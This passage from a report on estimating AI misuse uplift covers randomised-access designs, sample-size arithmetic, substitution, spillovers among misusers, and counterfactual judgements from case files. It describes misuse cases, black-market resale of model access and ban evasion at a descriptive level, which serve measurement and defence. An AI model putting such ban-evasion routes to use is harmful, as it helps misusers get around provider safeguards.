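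In their example, five people apply for three places, and four of them are "accepters", who would take a place if offered one. Offers stop only when the last place is taken, so the last person to receive an offer is always an accepter. On average, 85 per cent of the people with offers are accepters, compared with 80 per cent of those without. If accepters are more determined to cause harm, access will look more dangerous than it is. The bias is smaller on long lists. An analyst can avoid it by comparing the first three people in the ranking with the other two. Giving each person who accepts a place a weight of two-thirds also avoids the bias, and the estimate is more precise.

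A purely random ranking is hard to justify when some applicants have a much better claim than others. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomising which queue people join. It considers public housing, where people at higher risk of homelessness would have a better chance of joining the fast queue. The usual rules then apply, with the fast queue served first and people within each queue served in order of arrival.

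An AI provider could adapt this for a limited programme by giving low-risk applicants the better chance. Suppose 80 per cent of low-risk applicants and 30 per cent of high-risk ones join the fast queue, which gives a 90 per cent chance of access within six months. The slow queue gives 40 per cent. Simply comparing the queues would mostly compare low-risk people with high-risk people. Lee and colleagues instead use the difference between a person's chance of access after the draw and their chance before it:

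| Applicant | Chance before the draw | Change if fast queue | Change if slow queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 80% | +10 points | −40 points |
| High risk | 55% | +35 points | −15 points |

If r is this change, the estimated effect is the average of r × Y divided by the average of r × D. Within each risk group the changes average zero, so r reflects only chance. This estimate is a weighted average of the effects on people whose access depended on which queue they joined.

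The method assumes that the outcome depends on whether people get access before the end of the study, not when. This is doubtful for misuse, because someone can do more with a model in five months than in one. Lee and colleagues tested their designs on records of 2,317 people eligible for housing, with simulated outcomes. They found that a programme could keep much of its intended priority order with only a modest loss of precision. The greater difficulty for an AI provider is that few misusers would join the waiting list for a verified-access programme.

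### Experiments that a provider could run

No AI provider appears to have published an experiment that randomised access to a model, or the strictness of its safeguards, and measured misuse. Companies do randomise access to study legitimate work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Microsoft and 66 firms gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to a random half of 7,137 workers. Being assigned a licence reduced email time by 1.3 hours a week. Using assignment as an instrument, the researchers estimated that using Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week.

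The second figure is probably too high. It is calculated as if all of the saving came from workers whom the licence turned into regular users, but occasional users may have saved time too. The same mistake would be easy to make with misusers, since a single good answer could be enough for an attack to work. A provider should therefore also report the effect of assignment, which doesn't depend on how the provider defines use.

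A staggered release would suit the study of misuse better than withholding a model permanently. The provider would randomly assign existing accounts to an early or a late group, then compare the harm account owners in each group caused before the late group got access. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* describes a small precedent, in which researchers assigned each of 759 business students to use an AI tool before two of ten case discussions and randomised when each student had access.

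Misusers who hold many accounts would probably have some in each group, so the provider should put all the accounts it can link to one person in the same group. It should also keep the model and its safeguards unchanged during the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version and warns about people in the comparison group who use a model without permission.

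The provider could randomize the safeguard for low-severity requests near the cutoff, sending a random half to the older model and letting the new one answer the rest. This would remove most doubts about continuity and allow a wider band of scores than regression discontinuity does. The result would show only how much the safeguard reduces minor misuse, not how much harm the new model would do if it answered the serious requests.

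### How many accounts an experiment needs

Serious misuse is so rare that even a large provider might struggle to detect a substantial effect. For two equal groups with harm rates p₀ and p₁, the number of accounts needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose the new model raises the number of harmful accounts from 1.0 to 1.5 per 10,000. Then

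n = 7.84 × 0.00025 / 0.00005² ≈ 784,000

The study would need almost 1.6 million accounts, and its result would depend on about 78 harmful accounts in one group and 118 in the other. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Accounts per group |
|---|---|
| Rates of 1.0 and 1.5 per 10,000 | 784,000 |
| Significance level of 0.5 per cent | 1.33 million |
| Investigators find only 40 per cent of harmful accounts in each group | 1.96 million |
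| Assignment changes access for only a quarter of people | 10.7 million |
| Rates of 1.0 and 1.5 per 10 million | 784 million |
| Rates of 1.0 and 1.5 per 100 | 7,700 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes the stricter significance level for new causal claims. Imperfect compliance increases the required sample size much more than the stricter level does, because it shrinks the difference between the groups to an eighth of a harmful account per 10,000. An experiment on mass-casualty attacks would need an unrealistically large sample.

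The last row suggests that if 1 per cent of accounts with earlier safety flags go on to cause harm, an experiment limited to those accounts could be a hundred times smaller. But a provider would find it hardest to justify giving a stronger model to these users.

### The ethics of randomising access

The main ethical objection is that the provider would knowingly give some misusers a dangerous tool to learn what they do with it. The victims would not have agreed to take part, and some of the harm could not be undone. Relaxing a safeguard at random has the same problem. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that leaving some Facebook users unmoderated would expose other people to harmful content, and that malicious users could exploit the randomisation. Kireyev observes that an experiment on refusals means deliberately answering risky requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

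A provider can avoid much of this objection by randomising only the order of a release it has already decided on, or by adding safeguards for a random group. Nobody then gets a model earlier, or with weaker safeguards, than they would have without the experiment. In the example with 784,000 accounts per group, delaying access for the late group would prevent about 39 accounts from becoming harmful during the study. It would also make hundreds of thousands of ordinary customers wait, including people who would have used the model to defend their own systems.

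This reply depends on the release being justified in the first place. The original objection still applies if a provider releases a model early to get the data, or calls a release an experiment to make it look cautious. The provider would also need a rule for stopping the release if harm in the early group rose too far. Stopping would only partly help, since misusers would keep any code or knowledge they had already obtained.

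Giving one group an extra safeguard is easier to defend than changing the order of release. But both groups have the model, so comparing them measures the benefit of the safeguard rather than the uplift from access.

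## Switching to other models and effects on other people

Even a well-run experiment can mislead if the analyst looks at only one provider's service, or only at the people whose access changed. Misusers who lose access to one model may switch to another (substitution). One person's access can also change how much harm other people cause or suffer (what statisticians call interference).

### Accounting for substitution

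When a provider bans misusers or withdraws a model,

net effect on harm = change on the platform + change elsewhere

Here "elsewhere" covers rival services, open-weight models and crime without AI. Suppose 100 misusers each cause $10,000 of harm in six months with a provider's model, and would cause $4,000 without any AI. The provider bans them all, and they respond as follows (the numbers are invented):

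| Response to the ban | Misusers | Harm each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a new account with the same provider | 30 | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| Switch to another model | 40 | $7,000 | $280,000 |
| Carry on without AI | 30 | $4,000 | $120,000 |

Harm on the platform falls by $700,000 and harm elsewhere rises by $400,000, so the net fall is $300,000. But if investigators don't recognise the 30 new accounts, the provider's records will show a fall of the full $1,000,000.

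The model's uplift over no AI is $6,000 per person, or $600,000 in total. The fall in the records is larger than this, and the net fall is smaller because most of the banned misusers still have some model to use.

To estimate the change outside the platform, an analyst needs outcomes recorded there, such as bank losses, or at least evidence of how easily misusers can switch to other models.

### How good the alternatives are

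The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests open-weight and closed models on the same hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

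The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, but rated it below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were already publicly available. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The two institutions use different tests, so their results don't show that the gap has widened.

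The number of months by which open-weight models trail closed ones is a poor guide to harm unless one knows how much models improved in that time. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting Mythos no longer mattered much because open-weight models had progressed. That is plausible for a restriction meant to last for years, but too strong for one lasting a few months, because open-weight models were still clearly weaker than the best closed ones. Restricting a new model mostly delays access to its capabilities, and the net effect shrinks as the alternatives catch up.

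Misusers also switch models less readily than test scores suggest they could. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* quotes an analyst at the security company Expel who thinks hackers still favour Claude and ChatGPT because open-weight models require more skill and computing power. Skill is probably the bigger obstacle, since the open-weight models cost less to use in AISI's network attack. At advertised prices, each attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

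Illicit access lets a banned misuser return to the same model, often at a lower price. *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the identity-security company Okta found several services reselling access, including one that charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price and had 881 users. Okta saw discounts of 70 to 90 per cent across this market, according to *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026), and Google's threat team has seen discounts of up to 97 per cent. *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* (龙), drawing on an interview with John Hultquist, reports that some sellers promise free replacement credentials after a ban. A ban may therefore interrupt their customers' access only briefly.

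The number of customers resellers have is a poor guide to the number of misusers. Many probably just want cheap access, and others live where the provider doesn't offer its service. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers who supply China with American models.

### Substitution after other restrictions

Nobody appears to have measured how many misusers switch when they lose an AI model. Researchers have, however, studied substitution after other restrictions.

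Kreitmeir and Raschky studied both programmers' output during Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and Italians' attempts to get around the ban. They used daily data from 25 EU countries to build a synthetic control for Italy. Searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52.2 points above the control on Google's scale of search interest on the first working day of the ban, and averaged 20.6 points above it over the working week. Google scales interest separately for each country, so these points can't be converted into numbers of people. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 10 per cent (p = 0.039), while use of ordinary Tor connections did not change detectably.

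People in Italy clearly looked for a way back to ChatGPT within days of the ban, but the data don't show how many succeeded or how many switched to a rival. Anyone who succeeded would have appeared in OpenAI's logs as a user in another country, so the ban would have seemed to have a larger effect than it did.

Police action against denial-of-service-for-hire sites is a closer parallel, because the customers are misusers. These sites charge $10 or $20 a month to flood a chosen target with traffic until it goes offline. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy machines to count one common type of attack, whichever site it came from, so their count already reflects customers switching between sites. They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 as an interrupted time series, adjusting for season.

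In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 web addresses, which took seven services offline. Attacks fell 32 per cent below the expected level (95 per cent interval, 27 to 37) for ten weeks. When police closed a single large site, Webstresser, in April 2018, attacks fell 21 per cent (12 to 30) for only three weeks. Customers moved to the remaining sites, some of which couldn't cope with the influx, and one site that stayed online after the December operation ended up with about 60 per cent of the market.

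Closing Webstresser also had effects other than substitution. Several smaller sites disappeared, probably because they had been reselling its attacks. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent, which Collier and colleagues presume was revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

These estimates are probably less certain than their intervals suggest, because Collier and colleagues identified periods with unusually few attacks before matching them to events. They also had no comparison group for the worldwide figures.

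A larger operation in December 2022 took down about half of the active sites. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that more than half of the seized sites came back, after a median of one day, but with 80 to 90 per cent less traffic. Attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 per cent, for at most about six weeks. A site operator who looked only at their own traffic would have greatly overestimated the fall in attacks, partly because police had left other sites open and partly because customers switched sites. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites visited more than one of them, so many customers evidently knew of alternatives. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect.

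The painkiller OxyContin shows how a substitute can cancel the whole benefit of a restriction. In 2010 its maker replaced the pill with a version that was harder to crush, and so harder to abuse. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared US states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change, since the new pill should have mattered most where misuse was highest. Until 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly identical trends in high-misuse and low-misuse states, which makes the comparison more credible.

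Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent nationally. But each percentage-point reduction in the rate of misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on total overdose deaths, so tracking only OxyContin misuse would have made the new pill look more successful than it was. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, which suggests that the new pill caused the rise, rather than some wider change in opioid policy.

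### What carries over to AI

The percentages from these studies don't apply to AI. Heroin met an addict's need at least as well as OxyContin did, while open-weight models are still weaker than the best closed ones. A denial-of-service site carries out the attack itself, but AI is usually one of several inputs, so a malicious user who loses access to it can often continue without a replacement. Also, nobody can recall a released open-weight model the way police can seize a website.

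The way suppliers respond probably does carry over to AI. Alpert and colleagues note that new suppliers could not replace the old pill, so only its users could respond. In the market for attacks, operators also responded, by reopening their sites. AI is more like the market for attacks, since resellers open new accounts and developers release new models. Restricting a single provider should therefore have a smaller and shorter effect than restricting many at once.

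Switching can also make a misuser more dangerous, as it did with heroin. An open-weight model may be less capable, but its developer can't monitor or ban the people who run it, and AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of such models. Someone whose requests were refused by a model with stronger safeguards might therefore do more harm with a less capable one.

People who haven't yet started offending may be easier to stop than those who have. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones kept rising, and Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts deterred newcomers. If restrictions on AI also deter newcomers, a study that tracks only banned accounts would miss much of the benefit.

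### Misusers who affect one another

The methods in earlier sections mostly assume that a misuser's harm depends only on that misuser's own access. In *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding*, Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah (2026) use vaccination to show how this kind of assumption can fail. A person's chance of catching a disease depends on how common it is among the people they meet, which depends on whether those people are vaccinated.

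Misusers affect one another by sharing tools and selling services. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen API keys, so its buyers can benefit from a model without opening an account.

Suppose that 200 misusers would each cause $5,000 of harm if a model did not exist. Half of them get access to it and cause $9,000 each. The other half buy tools from them and cause $7,000 each. The model has added $600,000 of harm, of which $400,000 came from the people with access and $200,000 from their customers. Comparing the two groups would give an estimate of only $200,000, which is the $2,000 difference between them multiplied by the 100 people with access.

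Competition has the opposite effect. If the misusers with access instead take victims from the others, and the harm those others cause falls to $4,000 each, the gap is $5,000 and suggests an increase of $500,000, when the true increase is $300,000. Random assignment doesn't solve either problem, because the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without the model.

### Defenders' access

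Banks, software companies and other potential victims use the same models to find flaws and stop attacks. Observed harm therefore reflects what AI does for both sides. An invented example, in millions of dollars a year:

| | Defenders lack the model | Defenders have the model |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers lack the model | 100 | 70 |
| Misusers have the model | 150 | 110 |

A general release raises harm from $100 million to $110 million. That $10 million increase is the effect of the release net of defence, and it understates how much the model helps misusers. Their uplift is $50 million if defenders lack the model and $40 million if defenders have it. A government choosing between a general release and no release needs the $10 million figure. If it could instead limit the model to defenders, the relevant comparison would be between $110 million and the $70 million expected if only defenders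 had it.

The order of access therefore matters. Programmes such as Project Glasswing give selected defenders a model first, and AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. For the same model and misusers, an analyst would estimate the $40 million if measurement began only after defenders had fixed the worst flaws, and the $10 million if it began earlier.

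Defensive work can occasionally help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

### Comparing groups and markets

Researchers usually address interference by clustering, which means comparing whole groups of people who deal mainly with one another. In an experiment, everyone in a group would get the same access. Language communities might work as groups. The FBI's December 2018 operation had no detectable effect on attacks in France (−1 per cent, with an interval from −13 to +11), and Collier and colleagues suggest that a separate French-language market may explain this. For the comparison to capture the effects of defence, each group must also include the likely victims and the people who protect them.

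Clustering requires many more people, because members of a group tend to have similar outcomes. With m people per group and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 people per group and a correlation of 0.05 within groups, the required sample size is multiplied by 3.45. The earlier experiment with 784,000 accounts in each arm would then need about 2.7 million per arm. Effects also spread between groups of criminals, since the best-connected people do business in several of them.

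Another approach, an exposure mapping, summarises other people's access in a simple measure, such as the share of a person's contacts who have the model. In the example of shared tools, an analyst would look for misusers who neither have access nor deal with anyone who does. Their $5,000 is the right baseline, and comparing it with the customers' $7,000 shows the spillover. The analyst needs a record of who deals with whom. Confounding also remains a problem, because people whose contacts have the model may have been more capable from the start.

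An analyst can avoid mapping these connections by measuring total harm in a market, including harm caused by people without access. But there may be only a handful of markets to compare.

Paschalidis and colleagues developed a method for estimating how the average outcome would differ if everyone were treated rather than no one. It is designed for observational data in which people affect one another and hidden factors affect both treatment and outcome. They applied it to vaccination and COVID-19 deaths in US counties. The method requires a known matrix of who interacts with whom, which investigators of misuse rarely have. It also assumes that treatment doesn't respond to outcomes, but providers ban people for what they do.

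Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, don't need to know the network or even which accounts are of interest. Their problem is to estimate how a change affects the human users of a platform when some accounts are secretly run by AI. They assume that the platform assigns the change at random and can estimate each account's probability of being human. They then form groups of accounts that differ in their expected share of humans, q, and in the share treated, π. In simplified form, their model of a group's average outcome is

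average = δ_H q + δ_A(1 − q) + [τ_H q + τ_A(1 − q)]π + spillover

where δ is the baseline outcome and τ the direct effect of treatment, for humans (H) and AI accounts (A). The spillover depends on how many accounts are treated across the platform and on earlier outcomes. After fitting the model, they set q to 1 and project the outcome with everyone treated and with no one treated. The difference between the projections is the total effect on humans. In a simulated platform populated by language models, the method recovered this effect accurately.

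A provider could try replacing "human" with "misuser", but misusers are rare. If their expected share ranged only from 0 to 2 per cent across the groups, setting q to 1 would mean extrapolating to 50 times the highest share, and an error of $10 in a group's average harm could grow to $500. Groups of previously flagged accounts would help if the estimated probabilities were accurate.

### Which effect each design recovers

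If confounding and detection selection are under control, the designs recover different effects:

| Design | Outcome | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One provider bans misusers or withdraws a model | Misuse on its own platform | The change on the platform, not the net effect |
| One provider bans misusers | Harm by the same people, wherever it occurs | Single-provider effect, over the alternatives that remain |
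| All major providers ban the same misusers | Harm by the same people, wherever it occurs | Industry-wide effect, over open-weight models and illicit access |
| A model reaches some markets before others | Total harm in each market | Effect of release, net of defence |
| Defenders get a model first, then everyone does | Total harm before and after the general release | Effect of adding misusers' access once defenders have the model |

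The two designs based on bans leave defenders' access unchanged, so they come closest to measuring uplift itself. Both miss harm done by people who relied on the banned misusers' tools, unless the analyst tracks those people too.

Comparing misusers banned by one provider with similar misusers banned by all of them would also show how much substitution goes to rival services.

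## Judging the counterfactual from transcripts and case files

Providers usually assess uplift by reconstructing an operation from its logs and judging how well the people behind it would have done without AI. This works on a single case and needs no comparison group. The weakness is that Y(0), the harm without AI, comes from an investigator's judgement.

### Anthropic's assessments of September 2026

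In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes uplift as the "capability boost" from AI, or how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. These differ, since a group can gain capability and do no extra harm. Investigators look at speed, scale and depth. Anthropic doesn't define these terms further, but its examples suggest that speed is how fast an operation moves, scale is how many victims it handles at once, and depth is how far it gets into unfamiliar systems. The report doesn't explain how to estimate the harm an actor would have caused without AI, and it doesn't quantify the uplift in any case.

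The definition appears in the section on hacking, but Anthropic makes similar judgements about other kinds of misuse:

| Case | Logged or traced | Inferred | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking by one political activist | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | A year earlier, such a campaign would have required many skilled operators | How many targets the activist would have reached alone |
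| Planning of risky virus research | Thousands of messages over several weeks, all to older, weaker models | Uplift was limited and mainly clerical | How far the research would have got without Claude |
| Deceptive dating apps | Over 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 users and about 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Claude let the operators expand far beyond their human staff | What the users lost |
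| Network of about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | The network had no real audience yet | How large an audience it would have built |

For the hacking cases, the judgement is about how much labour AI saved. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and Anthropic argues that AI has made attacks cheaper while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged. To estimate the extra harm, an investigator must also judge what the activist would have done without Claude. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions, so more automation does not necessarily mean more harm.

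In the virus case, safety classifiers had limited the researcher to weak models. Anthropic based its assessment on the conversations and on what it knew of those models' abilities. The word "clerical" seems to understate help that included designing studies. In another biology case, a customer of an account reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The logs record the drafting time, but not how long the customer would otherwise have spent or whether anyone funded the work.

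Even the harm is uncertain in these cases, because Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. A third case involved virus research intended for a military institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

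The dating apps sent about 170,000 AI messages a day. If one paid worker could write 1,000 a day, which is a guess, the operators would have needed about 170 workers to replace Claude. They already paid real people to make video calls, so hiring was possible, but we can't tell from the logs whether they could have paid 170 more workers and still made a profit.

The fake news network is easier to assess. Harm can't be negative, so uplift can't exceed Y(1), the harm that occurred with AI. If almost nobody read the articles, the network's uplift up to that point was close to zero, however much work Claude had saved. Case files can therefore sometimes rule out a large uplift, even though they can't establish one. This requires good evidence about the harm, but Anthropic can't directly observe influence operations once they go live, so it relies on outside research and data from other platforms.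 It rated this network's reach in the second-lowest of six categories.

A large audience doesn't by itself show uplift either. Anthropic found people using Claude to write for Russian state media, and concluded that Claude took one employee's output well beyond what they could have produced unaided. But these outlets already had audiences and would presumably have filled their schedules without Claude.

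Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Investigators are more likely to find a case notable if AI seems to have made a big difference, so the proportion of high-uplift cases in the report is weak evidence about misusers in general.

### Blind expert estimates

Knowing who ran an operation can bias an investigator, who may assume that a state agency would have succeeded without AI and that two students would have failed. To limit this bias, a provider could give outside experts a file that leaves out the actor's identity, the outcome and the model's answers. The file would describe the actor's goal and the skills, money and tools the actor had before using the model. Each expert would separately estimate how much harm the actor would have caused over the next six months without AI. No provider appears to have published such an exercise.

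The provider can test the experts' estimates by mixing in files on operations from before useful AI existed, for which the true answer is known. Suppose the experts estimate that these older operations caused an average of $40,000 of harm, when the actual average was $50,000. They also estimate that a recent operation, which caused $60,000 of harm with AI, would have caused $40,000 without it. The uncorrected uplift is $20,000. Correcting for the experts' error raises the estimate without AI to $50,000 and halves the uplift to $10,000.

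The correction assumes that experts make the same proportional error on old and new operations. This may not hold, because defences have changed since the old operations and the files cover only operations that somebody detected.

There is good reason to check the experts' judgments, because people can misjudge AI's effect even on work they know well. In a study in early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their own tasks took by 40 percentage points on average, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. An expert judging a stranger's crime has less to go on, since they have only a file.

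### Estimating unaided time from transcripts

A language model can read far more transcripts than human experts can. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations, nearly all presumably legitimate, and estimated how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the time saving was about 80 per cent.

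The researchers tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. The rank correlation with actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own advance estimates, where 1 would mean that the estimates put the tasks in exactly the right order. Claude did respectably, given that it saw only each task's title and description. But it overestimated how long short tasks took and underestimated long ones, and the test did not cover the time saved by using AI.

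Anthropic's calculation also left out work that users did outside the conversation, such as checking and correcting answers. Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of productivity growth after a follow-up study accounted for how often Claude failed at tasks, The Decoder reported. An estimate for misusers would need a similar correction, because code that doesn't work saves them no time.

METR (2026) tried the method on 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each day's successful work. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

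The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. METR compares this with 0.67 for the developers in Anthropic's test, but Anthropic compared estimates with recorded times, while METR compared the model's estimates with other estimates. METR's correlation could therefore be high even if people and the model made the same mistakes.

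METR regards its ratios as a soft upper limit on uplift, mainly because people use AI to do things they would not otherwise have done. Of eight sampled pieces of one person's work, 3.5 fell into this category, and they made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time the sample would have taken without AI. Epoch AI used model judges in a similar way for engineers working on OpenAI's Codex and also treats the result as an upper limit.

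METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives an example. An engineer spends eight hours a day on documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The value of the day's work is

value = √(documents × code changes)

The engineer maximises this by giving half the day to each, and so goes from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each. There are three ways to measure the gain:

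| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old mix of work | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 67% |
| Value of a day's work | 4 ÷ √3.2 | 124% |
| Time saved on the new mix of work | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 200% |

Transcripts contain only the mix of tasks people do once they have AI, so estimates based on them give a gain of 200 per cent, while the true gain in value is 124 per cent. The order of the three measures holds if people divide their time optimally and know how much AI speeds up each task.

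The gap could be much larger for misuse. Suppose a fraudster who used to write in one language now has a model translate every message into twenty. A judge would credit the model with saving hundreds of hours of translation, although the fraudster would never have paid for the translations and may have found few extra victims.

Applied to banned accounts, the method would estimate how much labour a competent professional would need to reproduce the output. But the misuser may be a novice who would never have managed the work without AI, or an expert who already had the code. Time saved is also hard to convert into harm, because someone with 20 spare hours may use them for another attack or for something harmless.

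### Rerunning requests on another model

A provider could also send logged requests to a comparison model, such as an older or open-weight one, and have graders score its answers and the original ones without knowing which model wrote them. The provider would then see the alternative's answers instead of guessing at them. Running an open-weight model on the provider's own computers would keep customers' data away from other companies. The graders would have to work in secure conditions, since some answers could be dangerous.

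Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a similar comparison, using test tasks instead of logged requests. Here are some of the results for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs: median error | 181 km | 385 km |
| Locating photographs: share within 1 km | 18.0% | 16.7% |
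| Locating people from a week of posts: median error | 21.7 km | 26.4 km |
| Writing software for a simulated attack drone: share of launches that hit | 20% | 1.6% |

Opus 5's advantage over Kimi K3 is large for the drone software and small for locating people from their posts. For locating photographs, the advantage depends on the measure: Kimi K3's median error is twice Opus 5's, but it places almost as many photographs within a kilometre of the correct location, which may be what matters to someone trying to find a person. Graders of logged requests would face the same choice between measures.

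Rerunning measures how the models' answers to a fixed set of requests differ. The difference in harm can be much smaller or larger, because users react to the answers they get. Suppose the original model answers 90 per cent of requests correctly and the comparator 60 per cent. If users can tell when an answer is wrong and try up to three times, with independent results, they succeed 99.9 per cent of the time with the original and 93.6 per cent with the comparator. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 6. But if an operation needs ten correct answers in a row, without retries, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time with the original and 0.6 per cent with the comparator.

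Long conversations are also hard to rerun, because a user's second message responds to the first answer and may make no sense after a different one. The provider can cleanly rerun only the opening request. To rerun the rest, it would need testers to play the user, and their persistence and skill would affect the result. For agents that act on a victim's network, the provider would also need a replica of that network.

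### The probability of necessity

Investigators, courts and journalists often want to know whether a particular harm would have happened without AI. The probability of necessity is the chance that it would not have. In this calculation, Y is 1 if serious harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and D is 1 for people with access. Then

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | D = 1, Y = 1)

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much group data can reveal about it. If RR is the risk of harm with access divided by the risk without it, and there is no confounding, then

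PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

A risk ratio of 1.5 implies a probability of at least one third that a serious harm caused by a misuser with AI access would not have occurred without it. For example, suppose 30 of 1,000 misusers with access cause serious harm, compared with 20 of 1,000 similar misusers without it. At least 10 of the 30 harms would not have occurred without access.

The probability could be higher because access may also have prevented some harm, perhaps by leading a capable misuser to rely on faulty code. If 5 of the 20 who would have caused harm without access failed because they had it, then access was necessary for 15 of the 30 harms, and the probability is one half. These data are consistent with any probability from one third to 1. It equals 1 − 1/RR only if access never prevents harm.

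If exposure doubles the risk of a harm, the probability that an exposed person's harm would not have occurred without the exposure is at least 50 per cent. This is why some American courts have required a doubling of risk as proof that a product caused someone's illness. But *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) shows that this probability can exceed 50 per cent even when exposure reduces the overall risk. In the paper's example, adapted here to AI misuse, half the people are novices and half are experts. Access raises the risk of harm from 10 to 40 per cent among novices and lowers it from 80 to 10 per cent among experts. The average risk falls from 45 to 25 per cent, yet at least 60 per cent of the harms that people with access cause would not have occurred without it.

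Confounding can badly distort the calculation. Among the 200 invented misusers from earlier sections, AI users succeeded 28 per cent of the time and non-users 10 per cent, largely because the users were more skilled. The raw risk ratio of 2.8 would imply that AI was necessary for at least 64 per cent of the users' successes. In fact they would have succeeded 25 per cent of the time without AI, so the true figure is 3/28, or about 11 per cent. If access never prevents harm, Tian and Pearl's correction gives the right answer:

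PN = 1 − 1/RR + [P(Y = 1 | D = 0) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(D = 1, Y = 1)

Here it is 0.64 + (0.10 − 0.175)/0.14, or 0.11. The 0.175 is the success rate all 200 people would have had without AI, which comes from an experiment or a well-adjusted comparison.

Case files can't supply the risk ratio, however many there are, because each describes one person who had access and caused harm. The ratio also requires the number of similar people who had access and caused no harm, and the rate of harm among similar people without access. Tian and Pearl prove that even complete records of who had access and who caused harm put no limits on the probability of necessity unless an analyst adds assumptions or experimental data. Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2017) point out in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* that even the best possible experiment usually gives only a range for this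 probability.

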